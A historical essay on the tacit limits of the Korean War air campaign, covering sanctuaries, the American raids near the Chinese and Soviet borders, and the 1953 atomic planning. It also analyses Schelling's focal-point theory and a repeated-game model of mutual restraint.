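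After that, North Korea relied mainly on night raids by light aircraft, which American troops nicknamed "Bed Check Charlie". Many were Po-2s, fabric-covered biplanes that the Americans had no effective way to stop at night. According to Pacific Air Forces' *60 year air superiority milestone*, Po-2s killed two American soldiers on the island of Cho-do in 1953, the last American ground troops confirmed lost to an enemy air attack. The National Interest's *These Old Planes Terrorized U.S. Troops in the Korean War* recounts that in June 1953 four two-seat trainers set fire to a fuel dump at Inchon, which burned for three days and destroyed 5.5 million gallons of fuel. But the raids fell far short of the large-scale air attack that Washington had made its condition for bombing Manchuria.

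North Korea laid sea mines and placed artillery along its coast, including batteries on Hodo, near the port of Wonsan. These weapons endangered warships that came close to North Korea, but they could not reach the supply route from Japan to Pusan. Chinese bombers had the range to attack ships further out. In December 1951 three Tu-2s from Harbin practised "water-level bombing", and American analysts noted that the Tu-2 could carry two torpedoes, but China never used it against the fleet.

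### Means and choice, target by target

The three Communist allies had very different forces and different reasons for holding back, so a single explanation does not fit them all.

| Target | Who had the means | Documented order or reason | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line troops | Soviet aircraft throughout. Chinese light bombers from autumn 1951, but not Chinese attack aircraft. North Korea only in 1950 and in small night raids | China planned attacks, then dropped them because it had no usable airfields in Korea. Soviet pilots had orders to avoid UN-held ground | Lack of means for China in 1951, and a mixture later. Choice for the Soviet Union |
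| Southern airfields | Soviet bombers. Chinese light bombers from autumn 1951. North Korean light aircraft at night | Zhou reportedly stopped the Kimpo raid. Stalin rejected Kim's request | Choice for China and the Soviet Union. Lack of means for North Korea |
| Pusan | Soviet bombers. Chinese light bombers from autumn 1951, without fighter escort | Zhang reports a general Chinese refusal to strike south of the 38th parallel, but no order about Pusan | Lack of means for China until autumn 1951, then choice, helped by fear of losses |
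| Ships at sea | Soviet submarines and aircraft. Chinese bombers from 1951. North Korean mines and guns near the coast | China assigned bombers to attack warships but never sent them. The disguised Soviet pilots could not fly over the Yellow Sea | Choice for the Soviet Union. Uncertain for China |
| Japan | Soviet bombers. Chinese jet bombers from early 1953 | Zhang records no proposal to attack Japan and no order against it | Choice for the Soviet Union. Lack of means for China until 1953 |

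China's position changed in autumn 1951, but this is easy to miss from the targets alone, which were as intact afterwards as before. Pusan mattered most in the summer of 1950, when China was not yet fighting, and in the following winter, when no Chinese bomber in Manchuria could reach it. By the time Chinese bombers could reach the port, the front was stable and the UN army was no longer in danger of being driven into the sea.

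American estimates of the enemy's air capability were high. One that the State Department published judged that an air attack might inflict substantial damage on UN troops, ships, air bases and supply lines in Korea. The July 1952 estimate, printed by the State Department, warned that a major air attack could come with little or no warning, though it found no sign that the enemy intended a large one. Peng, however, told Stalin in September 1952 that Chinese pilots had enough courage but could not fly in formation. A commander with that opinion of his pilots might reasonably keep bombers at home even if he had no political reason to spare the target. It is therefore hard to separate completely what China was unable to do from what it chose not to do.

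The CIA judged in its *NIE-64 (Part I) Supplement* that the Soviet bloc could mount sustained air offensives against Japan, and Soviet submarines could have attacked the supply ships at any time. Stalin's wish to avoid open war with the United States was reason enough not to attack either.

North Korea showed no restraint towards the south. It used the few aircraft it had, asked for better ones and begged its allies to bomb Seoul. The UN rear was safe from North Korean air attack because the Americans had destroyed North Korea's air force, and China and the Soviet Union would not lend it theirs.

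### The evidence for deliberate reciprocity

Zhang goes further and suggests that Chinese leaders "seemed aware" that Washington had limited its bombing north of the Yalu, and that "in a reciprocal fashion" they refused to allow attacks on the American safe haven south of the 38th parallel. If this is right, that refusal was the Chinese half of the bargain that Vandenberg described to the Senate.

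There is little evidence for this claim. Zhang cites two Chinese books (the biography with the story of the Kimpo raid and a general history of the war) and quotes no order or telegram in which a Chinese leader connects attacks on Seoul with attacks on Manchuria. The endnote describes Zhou stopping the raid but does not give his reason. He may have feared that the Americans would bomb Manchuria in return, but he may also have wanted to protect the armistice talks. A month later, Moscow questioned Peng's plan to attack an American division while the talks were making progress. The losses over the islands in November would have been another reason for caution.

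Even if Zhou did fear retaliation, that would not show that Chinese bombers would have attacked the south if the Americans had bombed Antung.

The order of events also counts against Zhang's interpretation, at least for 1951. American aircraft had been under orders to keep out of Manchuria since June 1950, yet China planned in December 1950 to attack UN troops from the air, and in the spring of 1951 it assigned bombers to Seoul's airfields. If Beijing was reciprocating American restraint, it started only after more than a year. When Stalin turned down Kim's request in 1952, neither he nor Zhou mentioned the safety of Manchuria in the recorded conversations. Stalin's part in the decision also weakens the interpretation, because Beijing could not have kept or ended a bargain with Washington entirely on its own authority.

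Zhang's best evidence is where China sent its bombers. In November 1951 it sent them in daylight against islands in the north, where they suffered badly, but three months later it called off a raid by only three aircraft on Kimpo airfield in the south. Fear of losses alone does not explain this well, particularly if the Kimpo raid was planned for night, as Kim later proposed for such attacks. Chinese leaders had probably decided by early 1952 that their bombers should not cross the 38th parallel. There is no proof that they did so because the Americans were staying south of the Yalu.

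## How the limits were stretched and nearly lifted, 1951 to 1953

While Chinese bombers stayed out of the south, American aircraft attacked closer and closer to the Chinese and Soviet borders. Between August 1951 and August 1952, Truman approved attacks on three groups of North Korean targets that earlier orders had protected because of their location, but he approved no attacks across the border.

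### Rashin, August 1951

The port of Rashin had been off limits since September 1950, when Acheson persuaded Truman that it was too close to the Soviet Union. In *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Ridgway) to the Joint Chiefs*, Ridgway (1951) asked for permission to attack it from the air and sea. Reconnaissance aircraft had found large stocks of supplies there, as well as oil tanks, docks and railway yards. Recent intelligence also indicated that ships were secretly carrying cargo from Rashin to other ports on the east coast.

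On 3 August the Joint Chiefs asked Truman to approve bombing the port. Five days later they asked Ridgway for his plans so that they could assess the possible consequences. He replied on 10 August that B-29s could destroy the target in one or more ordinary raids without violating the border, and Truman approved the same day. The bombers could attack only when they could see the target, and their commanders had to brief every crew on where the Soviet and Manchurian borders lay. Ships could not shell the port without further permission. The Joint Chiefs also told Ridgway to give the attacks "no unusual publicity", which made it easier for Moscow not to respond.

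The approval left in force a broader rule from July 1951, when the Joint Chiefs banned all air and naval surface operations within 12 miles of Soviet territory. The ban set a specific distance for the earlier order to stay "well clear". Rashin was 17 miles from the border, so Ridgway could bomb it without breaking the rule.

The Soviet Union did not retaliate for the raid that followed. In 1950 Acheson had feared that Moscow might respond to an attack on Rashin by sending its aircraft against American ones. By August 1951 Soviet pilots had been fighting Americans over the Yalu for nine months, so part of what he feared had already happened and Washington had less reason to spare the port.

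### The Sui-ho power station, June 1952

The hydroelectric station at Sui-ho was a more delicate target, because it stood on the Yalu and supplied Manchuria as well as North Korea. The Joint Chiefs had banned attacks on the river's dams and power plants in November 1950 to avoid giving China an excuse to intervene. They repeated the ban when armistice talks began, but left the UN commander free to bomb North Korea's other power stations.

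Ridgway did not want to. Korean War Online's *The Air and Sea War, Mid-1952*, another chapter of the army's history, explains that he feared harming the talks and thought the electricity served mainly civilians. General Otto Weyland, now commander of the Far East Air Forces, disagreed. He argued that losing power would stop repair work in small shops and railway tunnels, and might make the enemy negotiate faster. When the Joint Chiefs asked Ridgway about the disagreement, he told them with some annoyance to wait for his recommendation.

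General Mark Clark replaced Ridgway on 12 May 1952. The talks had stalled over the return of prisoners, and Communist repair crews were mending railways as fast as American aircraft cut them. On 17 June Clark ordered attacks on all the major power stations except those on the Yalu, which he had no authority to strike.

The Joint Chiefs then went further than his order. According to the U.S. Department of State, they asked its officials on 18 June whether they objected to adding the plant on the river, and the officials thought they probably did not. The next day the Joint Chiefs told Lovett, now secretary of defense, that attacking Sui-ho was necessary to put the whole system out of action. Lovett, the State Department and Truman agreed within the day. Clark could attack at his discretion, but still had to obey the 12-mile rule and take "reasonable precautions" against bombing Manchuria by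 accident.

On 23 June, 35 naval dive-bombers and 35 jets attacked Sui-ho, followed by 124 air force fighter-bombers. Other aircraft hit power stations elsewhere in North Korea, and the raids continued over the following days. Time reported that week that the plants also supplied Manchuria, so it was clear that the raids had harmed China too.

The CIA memorandum *The Yalu Bombings* (8 July 1952) estimated that the raids had destroyed about 90 percent of North Korea's power capacity. It judged the effect on Manchurian industry even more serious, because Manchuria was already short of electricity. Dairen and Port Arthur had drawn power from Sui-ho since Dairen's own plant was moved to the Soviet Union. The airfield at Antung had stand-by generators and probably suffered little.

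More than 200 Communist fighters were on airfields across the river at the time of the raid, and none interfered, although Sui-ho was among the places the Soviet fighter corps was supposed to defend. CIA analysts thought it most likely that the low-flying attackers had escaped detection, and next most likely that the enemy was saving aircraft for a later offensive. They also considered whether new trainees had been manning the squadrons, or whether a Soviet-Chinese agreement on air assistance had expired in February. According to the army's history, many of the fighters took off in haste and flew inland. This fits the wish to save aircraft somewhat better than a failure to detect the raid, because the pilots learned of it in time to leave, though they may have had too little warning to fight.

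The enemy's response was mostly verbal. The chief North Korean negotiator, Nam Il, accused the Americans of provocation the next day. Chinese radio ignored the bombing at first and then denounced it at length, but the CIA noticed no implied threat of retaliation. Moscow's broadcasts played down both the plants and the raids. The talks went on. Kim Il Sung wanted to hit back and in July asked his allies for bombers to use against the south, but they refused.

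The raids angered America's allies. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, complained that nobody had warned his government, and Robert Schuman, his French counterpart, thought it highly desirable to keep the conflict within Korea. Acheson assured them that American policy had not changed, but conceded in London that the United States should have told the British beforehand as a courtesy. Churchill's government survived a censure motion, and a British general joined Clark's staff soon afterwards. Schnabel and Watson write that the raids isolated the United States further from its allies and from neutral governments such as India's.

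American congressmen instead asked why the air force had waited so long. Lovett gave one of them seven reasons on 19 July, including the effect on the talks and the possibility that cutting off Manchuria's electricity would invite a Communist offensive. The original reason for the ban, to keep China out of the war, had lapsed when China entered it.

Washington treated the Sui-ho power plant as a Korean target because it stood on the Korean bank of the Yalu, even though Chinese factories needed its electricity. China's leaders did not respond to the raid as they might have to an attack on their own territory. The limit that survived therefore depended much more on where the bombs fell than on who suffered from them.

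The damage to Sui-ho was partly temporary. In August, CIA analysts thought the plant might soon return to its earlier output, because the bombs had wrecked transformers and other surface equipment but not the generators deep inside the dam (CIA 1952). B-29s attacked it again on the night of 11–12 September. They were still not allowed to cross the river, so gunners on the other bank could predict their course, as at the bridges in 1950.

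### The targets near the Soviet border, August 1952

On 25 August 1952 Clark asked to bomb industrial targets in the far north-east of Korea, about 4.6 miles from Manchuria and 10.7 miles from Soviet territory. This time the request conflicted with the 12-mile rule.

In *General Clark's Request to Bomb Targets in Korea*, Allison (1952) records that he and three State Department colleagues did not object to the request, provided that there was no "inordinate publicity" and the Joint Chiefs did not treat the approval as cancelling the rule. They also wanted the British to be told two or three days beforehand so that they could protest. The Joint Chiefs accepted these conditions, Truman approved, and Clark was authorised to go ahead by 26 August. When Allison told a counsellor at the British embassy, the counsellor said only that "they look like good military targets" and that Churchill would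 know in the morning.

The raid, on 1 September, was the largest naval air attack of the war. Aircraft from three carriers struck several sites, including an oil refinery at Aoji that was eight miles from the Soviet border according to the official histories, closer than Clark had said. Enemy fighters were scarce over Korea that summer, and their pilots seldom wanted to fight.

The Soviets did not visibly retaliate for the raid, but Moscow did care about this corner of Korea. In November, when American carriers were again attacking targets in the north-east, Soviet fighters from near Vladivostok flew out to meet them and fought the Oriskany's Panthers. By then the Americans had shown that they would make an exception to the 12-mile rule for a good enough target, and Moscow could not know how many more exceptions they would make.

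All three decisions went to the president, although two of them concerned single sites or a handful of factories. This was slow, but it let Washington choose when to move a limit and what conditions to attach. If Clark had been free to interpret "close to the border", Moscow and Beijing might have found it harder to tell a new policy from a commander's initiative.

### American pilots over Manchuria

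The rule against crossing the Yalu was weakest when fighter pilots had to apply it themselves. Some F-86 pilots followed MiGs over the river during a fight. Others crossed to look for MiGs near the MiGs' airfields, where a plane coming in to land was low on fuel and easy to surprise.

Captain Dolphin Overton did this methodically. He visited a radar station to learn the MiGs' flight patterns and arranged for its operators to tell him when the MiGs took off. He then flew between the sun and their landing approach, and shot down five in four days in January 1953. At about the same time, his squadron commander, Edwin Heller, came down well inside Manchuria and was held prisoner until 1955.

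Overton's superiors found that he had crossed the Yalu for all five victories. They grounded him, sent him home and withheld his medals. They also grounded his squadron for ten days. By later accounts, American pilots crossed the river regularly, the colonel who sent Overton home was known to have done so too, and nobody before Overton had been punished this way. Heller's capture probably made the practice harder to ignore. When the air force finally gave Overton his medals in 2009, the citations placed the fights at towns in Korea.

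Commanders thus tolerated border crossings they could deny and punished one that threatened to embarrass them. This enforced the order poorly, but it let them avoid announcing either that the border no longer mattered or that American pilots kept violating it.

President Dwight Eisenhower, who had taken office in January, questioned the rule but left it in place. On 11 February, about two weeks after Overton's grounding, he said that he had never understood why the UN Command gave up hot pursuit to the enemy's bases (National Security Council, 1953).

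These violations did not end the other side's restraint, partly because losing a few MiGs over Manchuria did much less harm than a raid on their airfields would have, and an F-86 alone was no sign that bombers were coming. Moscow also had reason to avoid a public argument about air battles over Antung, which would have drawn attention to the pilots it was hiding. Beijing had complained publicly of border violations since August 1950, but it never used those complaints to justify a raid on the south.

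Another, simpler explanation is that missing airfields, fear of losses and Stalin's wish to avoid open war kept Communist aircraft away from the southern ports, and none of these changed when an American pilot crossed the river. If each side had been closely matching the other's conduct, the crossings should have drawn some response. The lack of one counts against a strict bargain, but both governments could still have had a looser understanding that only a deliberate bombing raid would end.

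### Planning for failed talks

On 23 September 1952, with the talks still stalled over prisoners, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Clark that if the talks failed, it might become advisable to remove every restriction but two. American forces would still not attack the Soviet Union, and would not use atomic or chemical weapons beyond what existing orders allowed. The options included air attacks on airfields and communication centres in Manchuria and China, a blockade of the Chinese coast and new offensives in Korea.

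Clark replied on 29 September that the enemy had refused an armistice because the United States had not applied enough military pressure. He thought it feasible to bomb targets north of the Yalu, but did not expect this to achieve its purpose unless combined with a blockade, and even then only thought it might. He assumed that the Soviet Union would stay out, and said this assumption had "the force of my convictions".

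His plan, OPLAN 8-52, reached Washington in October. It combined an advance to the line between Pyongyang and Wonsan, in three phases of about three weeks each, with landings from the sea and air, attacks on China and Manchuria, and a blockade. He needed seven more divisions, two of them Chinese Nationalist. The plan did not include atomic weapons, but he urged the Joint Chiefs to consider using them, partly to destroy air bases in Manchuria and northern China.

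Frank Pace, the secretary of the army, warned on the same day that any plan to force a decision with large numbers of UN ground troops was "simply out of the question" before 1954. The United States was short of men, money and artillery ammunition, and it was about to elect a president. Korean War Online describes planning for victory in these conditions as "an academic exercise". Eisenhower won the election and visited Korea in December, but Clark found no opportunity to present his plan and concluded that the president-elect wanted a truce.

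By then the talks were in recess. The American delegation had walked out on 8 October 1952, and full negotiations did not resume until the following spring. Washington continued to spare Manchuria throughout. This tested whether the sanctuary depended on the talks, but the test was incomplete because the Joint Chiefs avoided calling the recess indefinite, and because an outgoing president was unlikely to start a war with China.

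### Clark's request of February 1953

Clark (1953), in *The Commander in Chief, Far East (Clark) to the Joint Chiefs*, described a growing air threat. He counted 830 jet fighters, 250 piston fighters, 220 piston light bombers and about 100 jet bombers that could reach his Korean bases or move within range of them. A few Il-28 jet bombers might fly in low at night or at first light to trap the F-86s on the ground. At least 50 more bombers and 400 MiGs could then destroy them.

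He argued that to counter such an offensive, he had to reduce the enemy's air power before it began. He asked for authority to bomb Manchurian air bases when he judged that enemy air operations threatened his forces.

This went beyond the retaliation Truman had approved in April 1951. A threat to retaliate gave the Communist forces a reason not to attack first. If Clark could strike on warning of an attack, they would have had to fear being attacked even if they held back, and a false warning could have started the wider war. Eisenhower doubted the quality of any advance information Clark might get. He told his advisers on 11 February that the existing authority, which covered an actual attack, was enough.

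The Joint Chiefs answered Clark on 18 February. They agreed with his view of the threat, but told him to report the facts and his recommendation at once and let Washington decide. Clark's fears also show that the build-up of bombers had made the arrangement less stable. American officers had been grateful for Chinese restraint in 1951 because their airfields were crowded, and that crowding now gave them a reason to want to strike first.

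At the same meeting Eisenhower discussed another sanctuary, an area of about 28 square miles around Kaesong that both sides had agreed not to attack during the armistice talks. Clark reported that the enemy had filled it with troops and supplies. Eisenhower suggested considering tactical atomic weapons there, and John Foster Dulles, the new secretary of state, wanted to break down the "false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. Bradley thought it unwise to raise their use with the allies yet. Although an explicit agreement had protected Kaesong since the talks began, by 1953 American officials were discussing attacks on it as well as on Manchuria.

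### The atomic plans of spring 1953

The National Security Council's *Analysis of Possible Courses of Action in Korea* (1953), dated 2 April, sets out six options. Three would have kept the war inside Korea. The others would have added air attacks on China and Manchuria and a naval blockade. The most ambitious aimed to defeat most of the Communist forces and create a unified, non-communist Korea.

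The planners thought atomic weapons would remove threats to the UN army faster and more cheaply than conventional bombs. But they saw few good uses for these weapons inside Korea, and thought "any profitable strategic use" would mean extending the war. They also warned that using them would set a precedent, because the UN side generally offered better targets than the enemy. These included the UN airfields and the ports of Pusan and Inchon, whose safety Vandenberg and Collins had valued in 1951.

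Eisenhower returned to the subject several times in May. According to the National Security Council (1953) record for 6 May, he said that the atomic bomb had to be considered "simply another weapon in our arsenal". He asked whether four North Korean airfields might make a test target, and Bradley doubted that they would. In the National Security Council (1953) record for 13 May, military briefers said that no operation outside Korea would really be effective without atomic weapons. Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, warned that the allies might withdraw their troops and that the United States had to assume the Soviet Union would probably intervene.

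In *Courses of Action in Connection with the Situation in Korea (Analysis)*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended what to do if the talks failed and the president chose to settle the war by force. They wanted air and naval attacks on China and Manchuria, a ground offensive to the narrow waist of Korea, and extensive use of atomic bombs, all with maximum surprise because a gradual start would reduce the chance of success. The risks they listed included a long war with China, war with the Soviet Union in Asia, and global war.

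Eisenhower discussed the plan with his advisers on 20 May. His "one great anxiety" was a Soviet air attack on the nearly defenceless cities of Japan (National Security Council, 1953). Collins had no clear answer, and added that Pusan and Inchon would also be very good targets for the Soviet air force. The council then agreed to adopt the plan "as a general guide" if conditions required more positive action. This fell short of an order to attack, as Eisenhower had asked what preparations the forces would need to be ready by about May 1954.

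The discussion is good evidence that American leaders still valued their own sanctuaries. They weighed what they could destroy in Manchuria against what they might lose in Japan and Pusan, much as the generals had two years earlier. But Eisenhower was thinking mainly of the Soviet Union, not of a bargain with China.

### The dispute over atomic threats

Eisenhower and Dulles later said that they had helped end the war by warning Beijing that Washington would expand the fighting, and might use atomic weapons, unless the two sides reached an armistice. Dulles spoke to India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, in May 1953, expecting him to tell the Chinese.

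Historians disagree about what the Chinese heard and whether it mattered. Dulles told Nehru that the United States might step up its military effort and extend the area of the conflict, but the American record of their conversation mentions no atomic weapons. Nehru denied passing on a threat. Chinese leaders could still have inferred a threat from Eisenhower's reputation, American atomic tests and talk of widening the war.

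The timing is the main problem for Eisenhower's account. Stalin died on 5 March, and China proposed resuming the negotiations on 30 March, seven weeks before the council adopted its plan. Historians who doubt the threat's importance give more weight to Stalin's death and to the burden of the war on China and North Korea. Those who give the threat more weight point out that the final agreement on prisoners came only in June, after Dulles had spoken to Nehru, and that China had expected a tougher American policy since the election.

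The March offer came before the warnings of May, so the warnings probably did not bring China back to the table, though they may have hurried the last concessions. In April, American planners could not estimate whether even using atomic weapons would by itself bring the concessions they needed.

### Whether the sanctuaries would have outlasted failed talks

If the talks had collapsed in the summer of 1953, Manchuria would probably have stayed safe for some months. Eisenhower's advisers needed time to move forces, build up ammunition and persuade the allies. They also feared Soviet intervention, and the previous breakdown had not led them to attack.

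A longer stalemate would have been more dangerous. Eisenhower had promised to end the war and told his advisers in February that "we could not go on the way we were indefinitely". The Joint Chiefs thought that even an offensive confined to Korea would very likely force them to attack the enemy air forces based in Manchuria. By then they had also stopped recommending small steps, so the next change might have been a surprise attack on dozens of targets at once, which would have left either side little chance to find a new limit.

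The UN command could hardly have counted on its southern sanctuaries remaining safe after such an attack. China would have had little left to protect by holding back any surviving bombers, and Stalin's successors would have had to decide whether to defend their ally openly. They might still have spared Japan to avoid a world war, so the end of one sanctuary would not necessarily have ended them all.

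The armistice of 27 July 1953 came before anyone had to make these choices. The governments fighting under the UN Command had already agreed on a declaration to issue afterwards. The declaration, quoted in a later National Security Council paper, warned that if the Communists attacked again, the fighting would probably spread beyond Korea.

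## How Schelling and others explained limits without agreement

The governments that fought in Korea never agreed to spare Manchuria, Pusan or Japan. In *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, Schelling (1957) argued that enemies can settle on such limits without negotiating if a limit is obvious enough for each side to expect the other to recognise it. Schelling (1960) republished the argument as a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* and added an appendix on nuclear weapons.

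Schelling thought few wars are pure contests in which one side's loss is always the other's gain. Two governments can fight over Korea while both want to avoid a world war, much as a union can strike for higher wages without wanting to bankrupt the employer. The governments share an interest in finding a limit on the fighting, even if they would prefer different limits and cannot discuss them.

### Guessing what the other side expects

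Schelling gave puzzles to an "unscientific sample" of people to show that people can coordinate without speaking. In one, two people had to meet in New York but had not arranged a place or a time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon. In another, two people separately wrote down how much of $100 they wanted, and they received those amounts only if the total was no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 asked for $50.

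Each player had to guess what the other would expect, knowing that the other was making the same guess, so choosing by personal preference would not work. Schelling called an answer like Grand Central a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose it.

Schelling's puzzle about two army commanders is the closest to Korea. Each commander wanted as much of a map as possible without a battle, and had to draw the line his troops would occupy without knowing the other's choice. If the lines overlapped, the armies would fight, and if they left a wide gap, a clash would follow anyway. The map had several roads but only one river. Fourteen of the 22 people on one side and 14 of the 21 on the other drew their line along the river. The 15 who avoided it drew 14 different lines, so they had almost no chance of matching anyone.

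A focal point can work even if it is unfair to one side. In Schelling's puzzles, the player who did worse under the obvious answer usually accepted it, because he could not propose another without communicating. This helps explain how the Yalu could last as a limit although American airmen complained that it favoured the enemy, whose MiG pilots could retreat across the river to safety. Their complaint is not evidence against a tacit understanding.

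The experiments are weaker evidence about war than about meeting places, because Schelling told his players that they needed to match, and they knew that the other players had the same instructions. A government at war has to work out whether its enemy wants a limit at all. Schelling wrote that his analysis gave "no new strong sense of probability" that a future war would stay limited, and that the examples of Korea and of poison gas in the Second World War were more persuasive than his reasoning. He meant the theory to show where governments might find a limit if they wanted one.

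### Why a river that is also a border works

Schelling returned to Korea in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes at length. He writes that enemies in a limited war bargain over both the outcome of the war and the way they fight it. They bargain mostly through what they bomb and what they leave alone. An army cannot express a complicated rule this way, so its "proposal" has to be simple and rely on landmarks that both sides know. National boundaries and rivers are each unique, and the Yalu was "doubly distinctive" because it was both.

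A landmark also gives a government somewhere to stop. Schelling summed up the argument for stopping there with the question "If not here, where?" In a negotiation, someone who has demanded 60 percent can retreat to 50 and hold firm, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep sliding. Similarly, an army that falls back to a river can expect the enemy to believe it will make a stand there.

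The proposal of November 1950 to let American pilots chase MiGs six or eight miles into Manchuria shows the difficulty. Nothing on the map marked that distance, so Chinese observers who saw American fighters beyond the river could not have told whether the pilots were allowed to go eight miles or eighty. Even if Washington had announced the distance, it would have had to explain why it would not extend it later, when it had just given up the river, a much clearer limit.

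Schelling thought that "none" is easier to keep than "some" for the same reason. Two enemies who use no gas can both see what the rule is, but if they use some, they have to settle how much, where and against whom, and each may suspect the other of exceeding the limits. Similarly, he argued that a president who allowed an atomic bomb on the Yalu bridges because they were a unique target would soon hear about a second target that was almost as compelling.

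Schelling argued in his appendix that everyone expected atomic weapons to be different, and that governments could use this shared expectation as a limit whatever the weapons' physical effects. He was replying to the many officials in the 1950s who argued that a small atomic bomb was just a more efficient form of artillery. He proposed a test in which a group of people win a prize only if they all write down the same restriction on atomic weapons without consulting one another. He predicted that people who chose a simple restriction, such as no use at all, would match others, while those who specified sizes or distances would match few or none.

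He also explained why a side might keep to a limit it disliked. If it broke the limit, it could not be sure that both sides would recognise a new one in time to stop the war from spreading. On this view, Washington had a reason to respect the Yalu even when an attack across it looked militarily useful, because it was hard to see where else both sides would stop.

The Korean record supports much of this. The United States abandoned, one after another, the limits that depended on distance or type of target, such as those protecting Rashin and the Sui-ho power station, but it kept its ban on bombing Manchuria. However, the danger of a wider war was also greatest at the Manchurian border, so officials might have kept the ban even if a less distinctive line had marked that border.

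Schelling overstated Communist restraint. He wrote that the enemy did not "bomb anything in South Korea", but North Korean light aircraft bombed targets there at night. American fighter pilots, meanwhile, often crossed the Yalu into China. In practice, both sides tolerated small violations and avoided large bombing raids. That limit was partly a matter of degree, and Schelling expected such limits to be hard to maintain.

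### How the Korean limits formed

The political scientist Morton Halperin, who had written a book on arms control with Schelling, studied how the war came to be limited. Halperin (1963) called this a process in *The limiting process in the Korean war*. That word fits the evidence better than "bargain" because the American border rule began as a one-sided order, and later decisions repeated it, defined it and narrowed the area it protected.

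By October 1950 two restraints were in place. Each side had what writers on the war called "privileged sanctuaries" (China and the Soviet Union for the Communists, Japan for the UN Command), and neither had used atomic bombs. China's entry transformed the war on the ground, but both restraints held. Governments can evidently abandon one restraint without abandoning the rest, though China's decision to intervene could have led Washington to conclude that none of them still applied.

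Schelling distinguished between widening a war to avoid defeat and widening it to punish the enemy for breaking a rule. He put China's intervention in the first category, because he saw no incident or sudden change in American conduct that had released China from an obligation to stay out. This is only half convincing. China had military reasons to intervene, but Chou En-lai had also warned that it would act if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, and they crossed it days later.

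The 38th parallel is an awkward case for the theory of focal points. Schelling called it "a powerful focus for a stalemate", and it was one from the summer of 1951. But it was also on every map in 1950, when the North Koreans crossed it in June, the UN army in October and the Chinese around the end of the year. Each army crossed when its leaders thought that doing so could win the war. A conspicuous line could hold only after both sides had failed to win, so prominence alone is not a good explanation for why the Yalu survived as a limit.

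Schelling's idea of "unilateral negotiation" fits the exchanges of 1950 better. In one of his puzzles, a player proposed the letter R just before the organiser banned all communication. Most people in both roles then chose R, although the second player had never accepted it, because it was the only proposal that both had heard. Washington's public assurances about the frontier were one-sided proposals of this kind. Beijing scorned Truman's November assurance, but its scorn showed that it had heard him. In Schelling's view, a proposal can still guide both sides after one has rejected it, if nobody makes a rival one.

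However, hearing a proposal gave Chinese leaders no reason of their own to hold back. Two enemies can use a shared landmark to work out where to stop, but each still has to want to stop there.

### A repeated game of striking and sparing

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, can show when the prospect of losing an enemy's restraint is enough to make a government hold back. In a simple model, two powers each have a sanctuary within the other's reach. In each period of a war, both choose at the same time whether to spare or strike the other's sanctuary. The table gives illustrative values of each outcome for one side, and its rival faces the same game.

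| | Rival spares | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This side spares** | 3 | 0 |
| **This side strikes** | 4 | 1 |

If the two sides play only once, both should strike. By striking, a side gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival spares it, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival strikes. Both therefore end up with 1, although they could each have had 3 by sparing each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

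Repetition can change the result. Suppose that each side spares until the other strikes, and that one strike ends restraint for good. Let *d* be the weight a side puts on the next period compared with the present one. It is lower if leaders are impatient, and also if they think the war may end before the next period. A side that always spares receives 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A side that strikes receives 4 now and 1 in every later period, or 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Sparing is at least as good when

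3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/3. This threshold is the one-time gain from striking (4 − 3) divided by the difference between the payoffs for striking alone and mutual striking (4 − 1). Two fairly impatient governments could keep this bargain, because an attacker gains 1 once and then loses 2 in every later period.

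If a lone strike is worth 10 instead of 4, perhaps because it would cripple the enemy's air force, the threshold rises to (10 − 3)/(10 − 1), or 7/9. Governments would then hold back only if they valued the next period at least 7/9 as much as the present one.

If a lone strike is worth only 2, a side that expects its rival to spare does better by sparing too, which is worth 3. That side needs no bargain or threat of later punishment to hold back. Governments might be in this position if a raid would bring little military benefit and a large risk of world war.

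Even in this case the two sides could end up striking each other. A side that expects an attack still prefers to strike, because striking then yields 1 and sparing yields 0. With these payoffs, it should spare its rival only if it thinks the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, discusses a game of this kind, known as a stag hunt, in which two players can be stuck in mutual aggression because they lack confidence in each other, although both would be better off as friends.

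Third, a side may prefer to spare its rival's sanctuary whatever the rival does. In the example, this would require being struck without striking back to be worth more than 1. Stalin, who wanted no open war with the United States, may have been in this position over Japan.

The arithmetic shows when restraint can last, but it does not predict that restraint will begin. In the basic game, if both governments strike from the first day, neither has a reason to stop alone. Myerson notes that repeated games usually have many such stable outcomes, called equilibria, and that something in the players' history or surroundings has to direct their expectations to one of them. The threat of losing the other side's restraint can make sparing worthwhile, and a landmark such as the Yalu can serve as a focal point that helps both sides recognise what counts as sparing.

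The assumption that one breach ends restraint for good is harsher than what happened in Korea, where the limits survived the mistaken American raids of 1950. If the two sides instead punish a breach with one period of mutual strikes and then return to sparing, an attacker gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in the next period. This milder punishment lets restraint survive accidents, but it also makes a deliberate attack more tempting, so the threshold for restraint rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

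A known end to the war is also dangerous. If both sides knew which period would be the last, neither would fear punishment after it, so both would strike then. Expecting this, they would have no reason to spare each other's sanctuaries in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In Korea nobody knew when the armistice talks would succeed, which helped sustain restraint. Myerson also shows that cooperation can survive a known end if a different relationship follows. In his example, players face one prisoner's dilemma and then a stag hunt, and each cooperates in the first game so that the other will cooperate in the second. Governments that expect to live beside each other after an armistice may have a similar motive.

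### The same pattern without a bargain

Airfields and ports can stay intact under any of these versions of the game. They can also stay intact because a side has no usable bombers and so has no choice to make. The survival of both sanctuaries therefore cannot prove that the two sides had a bargain.

Bellamy argues that the United States showed restraint because Europe was its priority, an explanation that requires no deal with China. China also lacked forward airfields in 1951, and Stalin had separate reasons for caution. Together, these three factors explain most of the pattern that Schelling attributed to tacit bargaining.

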